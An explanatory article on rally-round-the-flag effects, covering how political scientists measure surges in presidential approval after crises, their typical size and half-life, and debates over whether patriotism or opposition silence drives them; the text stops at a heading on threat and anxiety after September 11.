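# Rally-round-the-flag effects and how long unity lasts after a shock

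## What is a rally-round-the-flag effect, and how is it measured?

A rally-round-the-flag effect, or rally effect, is a sudden and usually short-lived rise in public support for a leader or government after a dramatic event, such as an attack or the start of a war. The phrase comes from "Battle Cry of Freedom", a song of the American Civil War, and the political scientist John Mueller brought it into the study of public opinion in 1970. Murray (2017) notes in a review of the field, *The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, that most of the research since then concerns the United States. Most of this research also measures support by the president's approval rating, which is the share of survey respondents who say they approve of how the president is doing the job.

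Gallup first asked Americans about their president's performance in the 1930s and had settled on its present wording by the start of Harry Truman's presidency in 1945. Interviewers ask whether people approve or disapprove of the way the president "is handling his job". Because the wording stayed fixed, researchers can compare a rally in 1950 with one in 2001. Agiesta (2026), in *Gallup ends its presidential tracking poll*, reported in February 2026 that Gallup would no longer publish ratings of individual politicians. In its last reading, from December 2025, 36% of Americans approved of Donald Trump. Other organizations still poll on presidential approval, and CNN had counted 134 of their high-quality polls on Trump since his second term began. But anyone who compares a new rally with the old ones now has to use polls from firms with different methods, so it is safer to compare changes within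 each firm's series than to compare levels.

### Mueller's definition and Brody's test of it

Mueller (1970) treated rallies as a side issue in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*. He wanted to explain the whole course of presidential approval from 1945 to January 1969, during which Gallup asked about approval roughly 300 times. He used four predictors: the president's time in office, economic slumps, war, and major international events. Approval tended to fall the longer a president was in office, and the international events interrupted the decline.

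He set three conditions for counting an event, which he kept in his 1973 book *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion*. The event had to be international, involve the United States and the president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". The last condition excludes slow developments with no clear date. Because the conditions don't depend on how approval changed afterwards, an event can qualify without producing a rally. They also exclude domestic shocks, such as a hurricane or a bank failure, however much they affect a president's approval.

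Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, give the five categories of event that Mueller drew from the record, with examples:

- sudden American military intervention (Korea in 1950, the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961)
- major diplomatic action (the Truman Doctrine of 1947, which promised American support to countries resisting communism)
- dramatic technological development (the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957)
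- meetings between American and Soviet leaders (Potsdam in 1945, Glassboro in 1967)
- major military developments in a war already under way (the Inchon landing in Korea in 1950, the Tet offensive in Vietnam in 1968)

Several of these events were defeats or embarrassments. Mueller concluded that the public reacted to good and bad international news in about the same way, with a burst of approval. John F. Kennedy's rating reached its highest point after the Bay of Pigs fiasco. Mueller did not attribute all of that approval to the rally, because the landing came very early in Kennedy's term, before he had time to disappoint many people.

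Richard Brody, another political scientist, tested the list in 1991 by extending the record through the presidencies of Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan. He found that approval was as likely to fall as to rise after US–Soviet summits and major developments in ongoing wars. But more than three-quarters of the 45 military interventions, diplomatic actions and technological shocks produced rallies. Hetherington and Nelson add large attacks on the United States itself, which neither Mueller nor Brody had listed.

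The three-quarters rate probably overstates how common rallies are. Murray explains that critics faulted the early studies for using well-known historical episodes, which may be well known partly because the public responded to them. Later researchers used lists of events that others had compiled for other purposes, such as every major American deployment of force short of combat between 1950 and 1984, and found a far smaller average rally.

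### What "unity" can mean

A leader rally is a rise in approval of the person or party in office. People often call this national unity, but that term can also cover other things, which do not always change along with approval.

Trust in institutions may rise at the same time. Suzanne Parker found, in work that Murray summarizes, that after the 1991 Gulf War Americans thought better of the president, Congress, government in general and even the economy. Trust is harder to interpret than approval, though, because people's answers depend on what they have in mind when they hear the question. In January 2002, four months after the attacks of 11 September, ABC News asked the standard trust question with two different introductions. When the introduction mentioned the economy, health care, Social Security and education, 38% said they trusted the government always or most of the time, compared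 with 69% when it mentioned national security and the war on terrorism. Hetherington and Nelson infer that a crisis changes the standard by which people judge the government, and that trust falls again when they return to their usual standard. The 2001 rally did not enlarge the president's party. After the attacks, 32% of Americans called themselves Republicans, the same share as the month before.

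Issue consensus is agreement across parties that a problem is serious, or that a given measure is needed, whatever people think of the leader. Democratic leaders in Congress supported George W. Bush's conduct of the war on terrorism through 2002 while they attacked him over energy policy, corporate scandals and the economy. An approval rating combines those judgments into one figure. To find issue consensus, a pollster has to ask about the problem or measure itself and break the answers down by party. Issue consensus is usually more useful than high approval to someone who wants a law passed, because a popular president helps a bill only if he wants it too.

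Overall approval can also hide a growing division. The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between supporters of the two main parties on the same question. Take an invented country in which a president's rating changes after a crisis as follows:

| Group | Share of the public | Approve before | Approve after |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's party | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| Independents | 20% | 45% | 55% |
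| Opposition party | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Everyone | 100% | 45% | 57% |

Approval rises in every group and by 12 points overall. But the partisan gap grows from 60 points to 75, because approval rises most among the president's supporters.

There is reason to expect the opposite pattern in real rallies. Baum, in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, calculated that between 1953 and 1998 an average of 81% of Republicans approved of Republican presidents and 72% of Democrats approved of Democratic ones. A president therefore has few people left to win over in his own party, a limit known as a ceiling effect. Most people who are close to changing their minds are independents or supporters of the opposition, so Baum expected larger rallies among them, which would narrow the gap. The invented president could widen it only because a quarter of his own party disapproved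 of him beforehand.

A partisan gap in approval also differs from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement over policy. Someone can approve of a president's response to an attack and still despise the people who voted for him. Many explanations of both rallies and polarization rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians, officials or other prominent figures to their followers about what to think of an issue. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of a rally comes from these cues and how much from patriotism.

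### How researchers measure a rally

The simplest method is to subtract a leader's approval in a poll taken before the event from approval in one taken after it. Gallup found that Bush's approval was 51% on 7–10 September 2001 and 86% on 14–15 September, a rally of 35 points. As Baum emphasizes, the result is relative to the starting point. A president who climbs from 30% to 40% has had a bigger rally than one who goes from 70% to 73%, despite still being much less popular.

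Few cases are as clear as that one. If two polls each have 1,000 respondents, chance alone can shift the difference between them by about 4 points in either direction, so a single pair of polls is not enough to reliably distinguish a three-point rally from no rally. Long gaps between polls are another problem. According to Mueller, Gallup was asking its question twelve to sixteen times a year by 1950, only about half as often before that, and not at all during a president's re-election campaign. For some early rallies, the "before" reading may be two months old, with other news in between.

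Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, split the error in any before-and-after comparison into four parts that add up:

$$\text{Bias} = B_{\text{people}} + B_{\text{time}} + B_{\text{anticipation}} + B_{\text{misreporting}}$$

Comparing surveys taken before and after an event can mismeasure its effect. Different kinds of people may answer the two surveys, other things may change between them, and some respondents may have seen the event coming and changed their views in advance. People may also answer less honestly after the event. Bertoli and colleagues cite evidence from Singh and Tir that violent, threatening events make respondents more eager to give socially acceptable answers, so some of a wartime surge in support could come from people telling interviewers what they think a good citizen should say.

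#### Time-series models

Mueller's own method was to use the whole run of polls. A simplified model of this type reads

$$A_t = a + b\,M_t + c\,E_t + d\,W_t + r\,R_t + e_t$$

where $A_t$ is approval in month $t$, $M_t$ is the president's time in office, $E_t$ is the state of the economy, $W_t$ marks an ongoing war and $e_t$ is what remains unexplained. $R_t$ is the rally term. It takes its full value when the event occurs and shrinks as the months pass, and $r$ gives the size of the rally in points. The attraction is that a regression can separate the rally from a recession or from the ordinary wear of office, which subtraction cannot do.

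This approach requires the researcher to supply both the list of events and the shape of the decay. Mueller used the time since the last rally event, while Kernell (1978), in *Explaining Presidential Popularity*, gave each event a value that declined to zero over five months. Kernell assumed the five months, so they are not evidence of how long rallies last. The list of events mattered even more. Mueller had counted the start of every presidential term as a rally point, partly for technical reasons and partly because he thought an inauguration unified the country. When Kernell removed the inaugurations, the correlation between rallies and approval turned negative for Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson and was only mildly positive for Kennedy and Nixon. Much of what had looked like a response to foreign crises was apparently the goodwill that new presidents enjoy anyway.

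Monthly approval ratings also pose a statistical problem because each one resembles the last. Mueller acknowledged that the leftover errors in all his equations were correlated over time, which tends to make estimates look more precise than they are. Gronke and Brehm (2002), in *History, heterogeneity, and presidential approval*, argue that earlier researchers had misconceived what a rally is. They use a modified ARCH model, which lets the volatility of approval change over time as well as its level.

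#### Interviews just before and just after an event

Sometimes a shock occurs while a survey is under way. Gunmen attacked the Paris offices of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, during French interviews for the European Social Survey. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández compared satisfaction with the French government among people interviewed before and after the attack. Both groups answered the same questions from the same organization within a short period. If people's interview dates are unrelated to their opinions, the event in effect sorts them into two groups at random.

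That condition is one of two assumptions the design depends on, and it often fails. Interviewers may finish one region before starting the next, or fill their quotas of easily reached people early, and then the two groups differ for reasons unrelated to the attack. Researchers can check for differences in age, region or education and adjust for them, but not for traits the survey did not record.

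The other assumption is that nothing except the event separates "before" from "after". Opinion may have been drifting already, or something else may have happened on the same day. The 2016 attack in Nice, for example, fell on Bastille Day, France's national holiday. The shock also sets off reactions, which Muñoz and colleagues call collateral events. The government makes a statement, the opposition decides whether to back it, and news organizations choose a tone. The design measures the combined effect of the attack and these reactions. This seriously limits what it can show about why people rally, because one of the proposed causes, the opposition's silence, is itself one of these reactions.

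Re-interviewing the same people would remove the differences between groups, but Bertoli and colleagues warn that respondents may repeat their earlier answers, which would make a real rally look too small. Fieldwork ends after some weeks, so a single survey of this kind measures the jump in support much better than the timing of its decline.

### The half-life of a rally

The half-life of a rally is the time it takes for half of the gain in support to disappear. Suppose that approval stands $G_0$ points above its old level at the peak, and that the remaining gain shrinks by the same proportion every month. This is exponential decay. After $t$ months the gain is

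$$G(t) = G_0\,e^{-kt}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{k} \approx \frac{0.693}{k}$$

and two readings are enough to find the decay rate, since $k = \ln\!\big(G_0/G(t)\big)/t$. If a crisis lifts a president from 50% to 70% and four months later he stands at 60%, half of the 20-point gain has gone and the half-life is four months. At eight months one would expect him to be at 55%.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on the baseline. It assumes the president's approval would have stayed at 50% without the crisis, although approval usually falls over a term. If it would have fallen by a point a month, it would have been 46% by the fourth month. In that case 14 points of the rally remained, and the same polls give a half-life of almost eight months.

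Support may not fade smoothly. Trust in government fell from 64% to 49% between September and December 2001, held steady until April 2002, and then fell another 13 points by July. When support falls unevenly like this, the dated readings are more informative than any half-life fitted to them.

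## How large are rallies, and how long do they last?

Most international crises do little for a president's approval. Moore's *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect*, published a few days after the attacks of September 2001, lists the 16 jumps of 10 points or more that Gallup had measured since 1941. The largest was the 35 points that George W. Bush had just gained, followed by the 18 points that his father gained when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Excluding the 2001 rally, the median rally was 12 points and lasted 16 weeks.

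Only three of the 15 earlier rallies followed an attack on the United States or a threat to it: Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 and the seizure of American hostages in Iran in 1979. Approval rose 12 or 13 points each time. Moore links three more rallies to American military action and seven to hopes of peace, such as the 16 points that Richard Nixon gained with the Vietnam peace agreement of January 1973. The other two were for Bill Clinton, during the Monica Lewinsky scandal and again when the House impeached him. Mueller would not have counted those, because neither event was international.

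The 10-point cutoff is arbitrary and leaves out some near misses. Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings* shows nine-point gains for Harry Truman after the Korean War began and for George H. W. Bush after he invaded Panama in December 1989. But rallies are still uncommon when measured by net approval, which is the share who approve minus the share who disapprove and usually moves further than approval alone. In *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, Morris (2026) found clear double-digit gains in net approval in only three conflicts: the Second World War (19 points), the Gulf War (29) and the Iraq War (17).

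### American cases before 2001

The table uses Gallup approval ratings for ten events, four of which produced no gain. The last column shows the number of weeks from the event to the first poll in which approval was at or below its pre-event level.

| Event | Approval before | Highest reading afterwards | Gain | Weeks until the gain was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War begins, June 1950 | 37% | 46% | 9 | 12 |
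| Bay of Pigs landing, April 1961 | 78% | 83% | 5 | 3 |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | 61% | 76% | 15 | 35 |
| Hostages seized in Iran, November 1979 | 32% | 58% | 26 | 32 |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, August 1990 | 60% | 76% | 16 | 10 |
| Gulf War begins, January 1991 | 64% | 89% | 25 | 40 |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | 59% | 57% (next poll) | none | – |
| North Korea captures the USS *Pueblo*, January 1968 | 48% | 41% (next poll) | none | – |
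| Missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, August 1998 | 65% | 62% (next poll) | none | – |
| Bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, March 1999 | 64% | 64% (next poll) | none | – |

Several gains in the table are larger than Moore's because he compared the polls just before and just after each event, whereas the table uses the later peak. The choice of the "before" poll can matter even more. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, while Gallup was conducting a poll that put Jimmy Carter at 32%. Moore used the next poll as his baseline, which put Carter at 38% but was taken nearly two weeks into the crisis, when some of the rally had probably already happened. He measured a rise of 13 points that lasted 16 weeks. Measured from 32% to the January peak, the rally was twice as large and lasted twice as long. However, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December,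 so the last few points of Carter's rise may be due to that invasion.

Failed rallies are also hard to interpret, because other events can affect approval at the same time. The Tet offensive in Vietnam began a week after North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, so the seven-point fall in Lyndon Johnson's approval reflects both. Similarly, Clinton ordered the 1998 missile strikes three days after he admitted his relationship with Lewinsky. The Kosovo bombing is easier to interpret. Clinton's approval was 64% both just before the bombing and a week into it, and it had dropped to 59% by early April.

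Presidential approval rarely stays near its peak for long. According to Gallup's *Bush's High Approval Ratings Among Most Sustained for Presidents*, Johnson was the only president before 2001 who stayed within five points of his highest rating for more than a month. Kennedy's approval fell from 83% after the Bay of Pigs to 77% within about a week. Some of this rapid decline is a statistical artefact. Sampling error probably raised the highest of many readings, so the next poll will tend to be lower even if nobody has changed their mind.

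### The half-life of the Gulf War rally

Gallup asked about George H. W. Bush almost every week in early 1991, which makes his rally unusually easy to follow. It came in two steps. Approval rose from 64% to 82% when the bombing began, stayed near 80% through February, and reached 89% in the poll of 28 February to 3 March, as the fighting stopped. The half-life from that peak can be worked out as follows:

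1. Take the last poll before the war as the baseline: 64%, on 11–13 January.
2. Subtract it from the peak to get the full gain: $G_0 = 89 - 64 = 25$ points.
3. Choose a later reading. On 25–28 July, 21 weeks after the peak, approval was 71%, so $G(21) = 71 - 64 = 7$ points remained.
4. Find the weekly decay rate: $k = \ln(25/7)/21 \approx 0.061$.
5. Convert it: $t_{1/2} = 0.693/0.061 \approx 11$ weeks.

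Other baselines are just as defensible, and they change the answer a good deal:

| Baseline | Gain at the peak | Gain left in late July | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64%, the last poll before the war | 25 | 7 | 11 weeks |
| 60%, July 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait | 29 | 11 | 15 weeks |
| 58%, on 3–6 January 1991 | 31 | 13 | 17 weeks |
| 64% in early March, then falling by a point a month | 25 | 12 | 19 weeks |

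The polls of 58% and 64% were taken only a week apart. Moore points out that Bush's approval climbed as he prepared for war and won the backing of Congress and the United Nations. If those steps count as part of the rally, it should be measured from 58%, which makes the half-life about 50% longer than measuring from 64%.

This gain shrank unevenly. Bush's approval fell 12 points in the six weeks after the peak, only 6 in the next fifteen weeks, and then 19 between late July and late November. In the polls, half of the gain over the 64% baseline was gone by the end of April, after eight weeks rather than eleven.

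An exponential curve also can't fall below its baseline, but Bush's approval was down to 46% by January 1992. Gallup attributes his slump to economic trouble, particularly rising unemployment. If the economy was already lowering his approval during 1991, then the falling baseline is the most realistic of the four, and the war was still helping him after October, even though his approval was by then below its pre-war level. These polls can't narrow the half-life much beyond a range of three to five months.

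That figure also doesn't carry over to other rallies, even for the same president. Bush's rally over Kuwait in August 1990 lasted about six weeks and then collapsed. A national poll in Pew Research Center's *Bush Approval Rating Plummets, Times Mirror Survey Finds* (1990) showed his approval down 13 points by early October, during an argument over the federal budget and the prospect of higher gasoline taxes. It fell while American troops were still in the Gulf and Iraq still held Kuwait.

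### The average military dispute

*Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) avoided the bias towards famous crises by studying all 193 militarized interstate disputes recorded for the United States between 1933 and 1992 by the Correlates of War project. The project is an academic database of conflicts between states. A militarized dispute can be a war, a threat to use force, or a show of force, such as moving warships. The average change in the president's popularity after a use of force was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

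Approval rose more when the United States started the dispute and wanted to change the existing situation, when a full war began, and when the *New York Times* gave the story a prominent headline. Rallies were also more likely when the White House made a statement and both parties supported the policy. Baker and Oneal conclude that presentation matters most. Their evidence is only suggestive, because editors give big headlines to events that would have alarmed people anyway, and presidents speak publicly about the crises they expect to matter.

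An average near zero can also hide movement in particular groups. Baum studied major American uses of force between 1953 and 1998 with 834 Gallup polls, and analysed Democrats, Republicans and independents separately. The gains came mostly from independents and the opposition party, as the ceiling effect would predict. They were also larger when the economy was weak. Lukewarm supporters already approve of the president in good times, but a recession turns them into lukewarm critics, and a crisis can then win them back.

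Baum applied the same reasoning to Congress. Opposition supporters approved of the president less when their party controlled at least one chamber. On average, 38% of Democrats approved of a Republican president in those periods, compared with 52% when his own party held both chambers. Lower approval leaves more people who could rally to the president, but an opposition party with power in Congress also has a better platform for criticizing him. Baum draws on work by Tim Groeling, who argues that journalists give heavy coverage to opposition leaders who unexpectedly support the president, and that the leaders' followers find such support especially credible. Divided government could therefore produce larger rallies if opposition leaders decide to support the president.

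The ceiling effect explains only part of the difference between rallies. Baum asks why Franklin Roosevelt gained 12 points after Pearl Harbor when George W. Bush gained almost three times as many in 2001. Roosevelt began at 72%, so at most 28% of the public was left to win over, and he won 43% of that group. Bush began at 51%, so he had more people left to win over (at most 49%), but he also won a larger share of them (71%).

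International approval also seems to make rallies larger. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found that rallies were 8 to 9 points larger when the UN Security Council supported the American action. But the Council has seldom authorized American military action, and the Gulf War is one of the few cases, so a few unusual conflicts may account for much of the estimate. Council support may also accompany other things that increase a rally, such as an obvious aggressor or agreement between Democrats and Republicans.

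The average effect may even be negative outside the United States. Seo and Horiuchi (2024), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, analysed 34,118 survey responses around 46 militarized disputes in 27 countries. They treated the disputes as natural experiments, so their estimates depend less on modelling everything else that affects approval. Support for the national leader fell on average, though by less in some circumstances. Seo and Horiuchi conclude that leaders generally lose support after a dispute and can't rely on one to make them popular.

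This study is the best evidence that the typical dispute doesn't cause a rally, and it covers far more countries than the American studies. But it doesn't rule out large rallies. With about 740 responses per dispute, it is much better at estimating the average effect than at identifying an exceptional case, and its 46 disputes are unlikely to include many on the scale of the Gulf War.

### After terrorist attacks

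Research on terrorism gives a more positive average. Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, statistically pools results from 326 studies conducted from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. It converts each result into a correlation coefficient, $r$, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Of the 1,733 estimates, 360 measure rally effects, which include trust in leaders and attachment to the nation as well as approval.

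| Group of estimates | Pooled correlation between terrorism and rally attitudes |
|---|---|
| All | 0.090 |
| Studies in the United States | 0.155 |
| Studies in Israel | 0.004 |
| Studies in other countries | 0.053 |
| Studies that refer to 11 September 2001 | 0.224 |
| Studies that do not | 0.061 |

The 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about 0.055 to 0.127. Godefroidt describes the association as small, and smaller than terrorism's association with hostility to outsiders (0.126) or conservative attitudes (0.131). Suppose a pollster interviews half of a sample before an attack and half after it, and about half of all respondents approve of the leader. A correlation of 0.09 would then mean a 9-point gap in approval between the two halves. The correlation for 2001 would mean a gap of 22 points, and the one for Israel a gap of less than half a point.

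This translation can't be applied directly to Godefroidt's average. Many of the studies she pooled asked people at one time how worried or angry they were about terrorism and related the answers to their political attitudes, rather than comparing people before and after an attack. People who trust the government may be more inclined to believe its warnings, so part of the correlation may not be an effect of terrorism. Godefroidt also found signs of publication bias in the rally studies but little elsewhere in her data. If researchers or journals tended to leave null results unpublished, the true average is below 0.09. Only 7% of all the studies followed opinion over time, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about how long rallies last.

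Whether a study concerned the September 11 attacks accounts for 32% of the variation in rally effects between the manuscripts Godefroidt collected. Effects were also larger when researchers asked about incumbents, Republicans and especially George W. Bush. She suggests that researchers may largely have measured a rally around Bush.

Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, avoided some of these difficulties by running every comparison themselves. They looked for jihadist attacks that killed at least one civilian while European Social Survey interviews were under way, and found eight natural experiments in five countries. The survey uses the same questions in every country, and the researchers reported all eight results, so publication bias could not hide cases without a rally.

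Naegel and colleagues found that trust in at least some institutions rose after attacks in the Netherlands in 2004, Israel in 2012 and France in 2015. They found no effect in Germany in 2015 or France in 2018, and in Russia in 2012 trust in political institutions fell substantially. The pooled effects were not statistically significant. They conclude that much of the earlier European evidence came from outliers such as the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. A fixed national tendency to rally can't explain why France rallied after one attack but not after another three years later. The study measured trust in institutions, and a president's approval might have moved differently.

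### Why the averages differ so much

Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose their events. Moore's list contains only cases in which approval rose by at least 10 points, so researchers can't use it to estimate how approval responds to crises in general. Baker and Oneal's list contains everything from a world war to minor confrontations that few Americans heard about. Both lists can be accurate. Suppose that 10 of 193 disputes each raise approval by 12 points and the rest have no effect. The average rally is then 0.6 points, which no ordinary poll could detect, but a list of only those ten disputes would show an average of 12 points. For a new crisis about which little is known, the average over all disputes is the better first guess.

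That guess should change with the type of event. Murray concludes from her review that only wars and other spectacular events, such as a large terrorist attack, consistently produce sizeable rallies. Such events reach people who ignore politics and are hard to treat as routine party business. Most militarized disputes never escalate to that level. The early months of COVID-19 also produced rallies in some countries, so the event doesn't have to be military.

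Leaders also choose when to use force, which makes the American averages hard to interpret as effects. A president who expects the opposition to object may avoid a confrontation, which would keep a failed rally out of the data. A president in political trouble may be tempted to act during a recession, which is when Baum found the largest gains. Both choices would make observed rallies larger than those that would follow crises arriving at random. But foreign governments may also provoke a dispute when a leader looks weak, so the net bias could go in either direction. Leaders have less control over the timing of attacks by outsiders, which is one reason to treat terrorism and chosen wars separately.

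When a government chooses to go to war, part of the rally can also come before the fighting starts, because people expect it. Baum expected smaller gains when the public was already concentrating on foreign affairs. Bush gained six points in the week before the Gulf War. Comparing polls from immediately before and after the first bombs would miss that gain, while starting from the previous summer would also include the effects of half a year of unrelated news.

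The size of a rally also varies by country, though the reasons are less clear. Godefroidt's American estimates are almost three times those from other countries, excluding Israel, but many of them concern 2001, so the gap may reflect that one attack more than anything about Americans. The near-zero result for Israel could mean that people who live with repeated attacks stop rallying after each one, or that their support for their leaders' security policy is already as high as it will go. Her averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

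Estimates of rally size vary partly because polls ask different questions. Lai and Reiter (2005), in *Rally 'Round the Union Jack?*, measured British rallies from 1948 to 2001 by whether more people intended to vote for the ruling party. They found a rally during the Falklands War of 1982. Changing one's vote is a bigger step than telling a pollster that the prime minister is doing a good job, so a crisis that moves approval by 10 points might move voting intention by much less. Comparing British voting intention with American approval ratings would then make the British look less inclined to rally than they are.

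## Do people rally from patriotism, from fear, or because critics fall silent?

Political scientists have two main explanations for why approval jumps after some crises and not others. According to the patriotism account, a threat arouses people's attachment to the nation, which the leader symbolizes. According to the opinion-leadership account, people support the leader because opposition politicians have stopped giving them reasons not to. Psychologists have also asked whether fear or anger makes people rally.

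### The two accounts

Mueller attributed rallies to patriotism in 1970, and Jong Lee, another political scientist, argued along the same lines in 1977. Their explanation has four steps:

1. A sudden event abroad threatens the country.
2. People begin to think of themselves as Americans first and as Democrats or Republicans second.
3. The president symbolizes the nation, so they direct their loyalty towards him.
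4. Some people who disapproved of him a week ago now tell pollsters that they approve.

None of these steps depends on what other politicians say. If the account is right, any clear threat to the country should produce a rally. Some early writers expected rallies to be that regular. *United or Divided?* (2026) quotes one who thought the public "invariably" backed a president in an international crisis, however unwise his policies.

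Richard Brody and Catherine Shapiro challenged this view in 1989, and Brody developed their alternative in his 1991 book *Assessing the President*. It also has four steps:

1. An international crisis breaks out, and most people know too little about foreign affairs to judge it for themselves.
2. Opposition leaders keep quiet or make cautiously supportive statements.
3. Journalists rely on politicians for criticism of policy, so they have little criticism to report.
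4. The public hears only the president's version of events and gives him the benefit of the doubt.

In *International Crises and Public Support for President Clinton*, Brody (2000) called opposition silence and news coverage "necessary and sufficient" for a rally. A rally despite loud opposition criticism would show that silence isn't necessary, and a well-covered crisis in which the opposition kept quiet but approval stayed flat would show that the two conditions together aren't sufficient.

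Brody also proposed a way to predict the size of a rally:

$$\text{size of rally} = f(N \times C)$$

$N$ is the amount of news coverage of the crisis, for example its share of the three television networks' evening news. $C$ measures how far comments by congressional leaders of both parties are supportive or neutral rather than critical. Because the formula multiplies the two, there should be no rally if the parties quarrel under heavy coverage or if they agree but get no coverage.

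### The disputed cases

Gerald Ford's approval rose after Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, in May 1975, but Lyndon Johnson's had fallen after North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo* seven years earlier. Brody argued that patriotism can't explain the difference, since in both cases a foreign government had seized an American ship. Hetherington and Nelson replied that only Ford aroused patriotic feeling, because he ordered Marines to free the *Mayaguez*, while Johnson left the *Pueblo* in North Korean hands.

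This reply amends the patriotism account by requiring the president to respond forcefully to the threat. The amended account has trouble explaining why Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points during the Iran hostage crisis, before he had tried to free the hostages by force. The seizures of the Pueblo and the Mayaguez don't clearly support Brody's account either. His account explains them only if opposition leaders criticized Johnson more than Ford, and Johnson's ratings also reflect the Tet offensive.

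Ford's approval may also have risen simply because people liked what he did. Brody describes a 1995 study in which David Burbach compared several models of rallies across 50 cases from 1953 to 1991. Approval rose by an average of 3.8 points. In the best-performing model, people compare a president's actions and their results with what they wanted. Americans were most likely to approve of force that protected Americans abroad, and least likely to approve of humanitarian missions or intervention in another country's internal affairs. Brody objected that Burbach's list included long campaigns, such as the bombing of North Vietnam, in which success and failure naturally affect approval. Researchers had developed the idea of a rally to explain why approval rises when a policy has just failed.

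Two other episodes suggest that opposition leaders follow the public. John Connally, a Republican candidate for president, criticized Carter the day after militants seized the hostages in Tehran. The public reacted so angrily that he reversed himself, saying that "we have only one president" and that it was time to rally behind him. After Ronald Reagan invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada in 1983, Democratic leaders in Congress accused him of "gunboat diplomacy". They too met a hostile response and soon fell silent or supported Reagan.

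Hetherington and Nelson use these episodes to argue that the opinion-leadership account risks being circular. They think opposition leaders usually stay silent because they are convinced the public already supports the president. If so, silence and rallies would occur together even if silence had no effect on anyone's opinion.

Brody knew about both episodes and interpreted them differently. They seem hard to reconcile with his explanation, because in each case the public turned on the critics while they were still criticizing the president. But the critics' later silence could still have made the rallies larger or longer, because opposition supporters heard fewer reasons to disapprove once Connally and the Democrats had backed down. We can also infer little from two retreats about how often politicians criticize a president in a crisis without provoking a public backlash.

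### A crisis in which the opposition kept talking

Researchers can avoid this circularity by studying a crisis in which opposition leaders kept criticizing the president. Brody studied one from February 1998, when Bill Clinton threatened to bomb Iraq because Saddam Hussein had shut down United Nations arms inspections. The crisis was on the front page of the *New York Times* most days for three weeks. Trent Lott and Newt Gingrich, the Republican leaders of the Senate and the House, wanted Clinton to remove Saddam rather than just restart the inspections. Other senior Republicans complained that his aims were unclear.

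Clinton's approval didn't rise. ABC News and the *Washington Post* measured it at 67% just before the crisis, 67% in the middle and 63% three weeks afterwards. In Gallup's polls it fell from 69% to 66% and then 63%. A CBS News and *New York Times* poll recorded a 15-point jump, but it came before the crisis reached the front page, and Brody attributes it to Clinton's State of the Union address.

The case fits Brody's account, but other explanations also work. A supporter of the patriotism account could say there was nothing to rally around, because Iraq had not attacked any Americans and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated a settlement before Clinton used force. Also, by Brody's count, 65% of the electorate strongly approved or disapproved of Clinton at the time of the crisis, up from 45% in 1993, so fewer people were open to persuasion by anyone. Brody himself says that a single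 case can be suggestive at best.

### Patriotism at the start, opinion leadership later

By 2001 Brody had changed his position somewhat. Hetherington and Nelson report that he conceded that patriotism better explained the start of the rally after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. He also predicted that researchers would find both patriotism and opinion leadership at work after the attacks of September 11.

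Hetherington and Nelson combine the two accounts, arguing that patriotism explains why a rally starts, while the opposition's willingness to criticize the president largely explains how long it lasts. The president's success also matters. Carter's approval fell steeply when his efforts to free the hostages kept failing.

Hetherington and Nelson trace this sequence to the American constitution, which makes the president both chief of state, representing the whole nation like the British monarch, and chief of government, a party politician like the British prime minister. American children feel warmly about the president before they know what he does, as British children do about the monarch. After John F. Kennedy's assassination, many Americans grieved as people normally do for a close friend or relative. Hetherington and Nelson think a crisis makes the public see the president as chief of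 state for a while. Then people go back to judging him as chief of government, and the opposition's criticism counts again.

The two-stage idea is more convincing than the constitutional explanation for it. Britain's ruling party gained support during the Falklands War, although the prime minister was not head of state. *Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust* (Roccato, Colloca and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found rising trust in national governments across 15 European countries early in the pandemic, and most of those countries have a separate head of state. A prime minister can apparently benefit from national feeling without being head of state.

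In the two-stage view, the opposition's behaviour also affects what happens after the first surge more than the surge itself. Opposition leaders who doubt a president's plan may have to wait until the public is more receptive. Those who agree with a measure can keep their supporters behind it for longer by saying so, whatever they think of the president.

### Perceived threat, anxiety and anger

Patriotism might depend on an emotional reaction to the threat. *Threat, Politics, and Attitudes* notes that earlier models emphasized anxiety and the desire for security, with frightened people looking to the president for protection. To test this, researchers have to separate three reactions that an attack usually causes together: perceived threat (the belief that more harm is likely), anxiety (feeling scared or worried), and anger (hostility towards whoever is responsible, often with a desire to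 punish them).

*The emotional effect of terrorism* (2024), a study of Twitter posts, found that fear and anger rose more than other negative emotions after attacks and stayed high longest. Fear comes from feeling personally at risk or weak, while anger comes from feeling relatively strong and wanting revenge. People who agree about how dangerous an enemy is can therefore want different things from their government.

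#### Threat and anxiety after September 11

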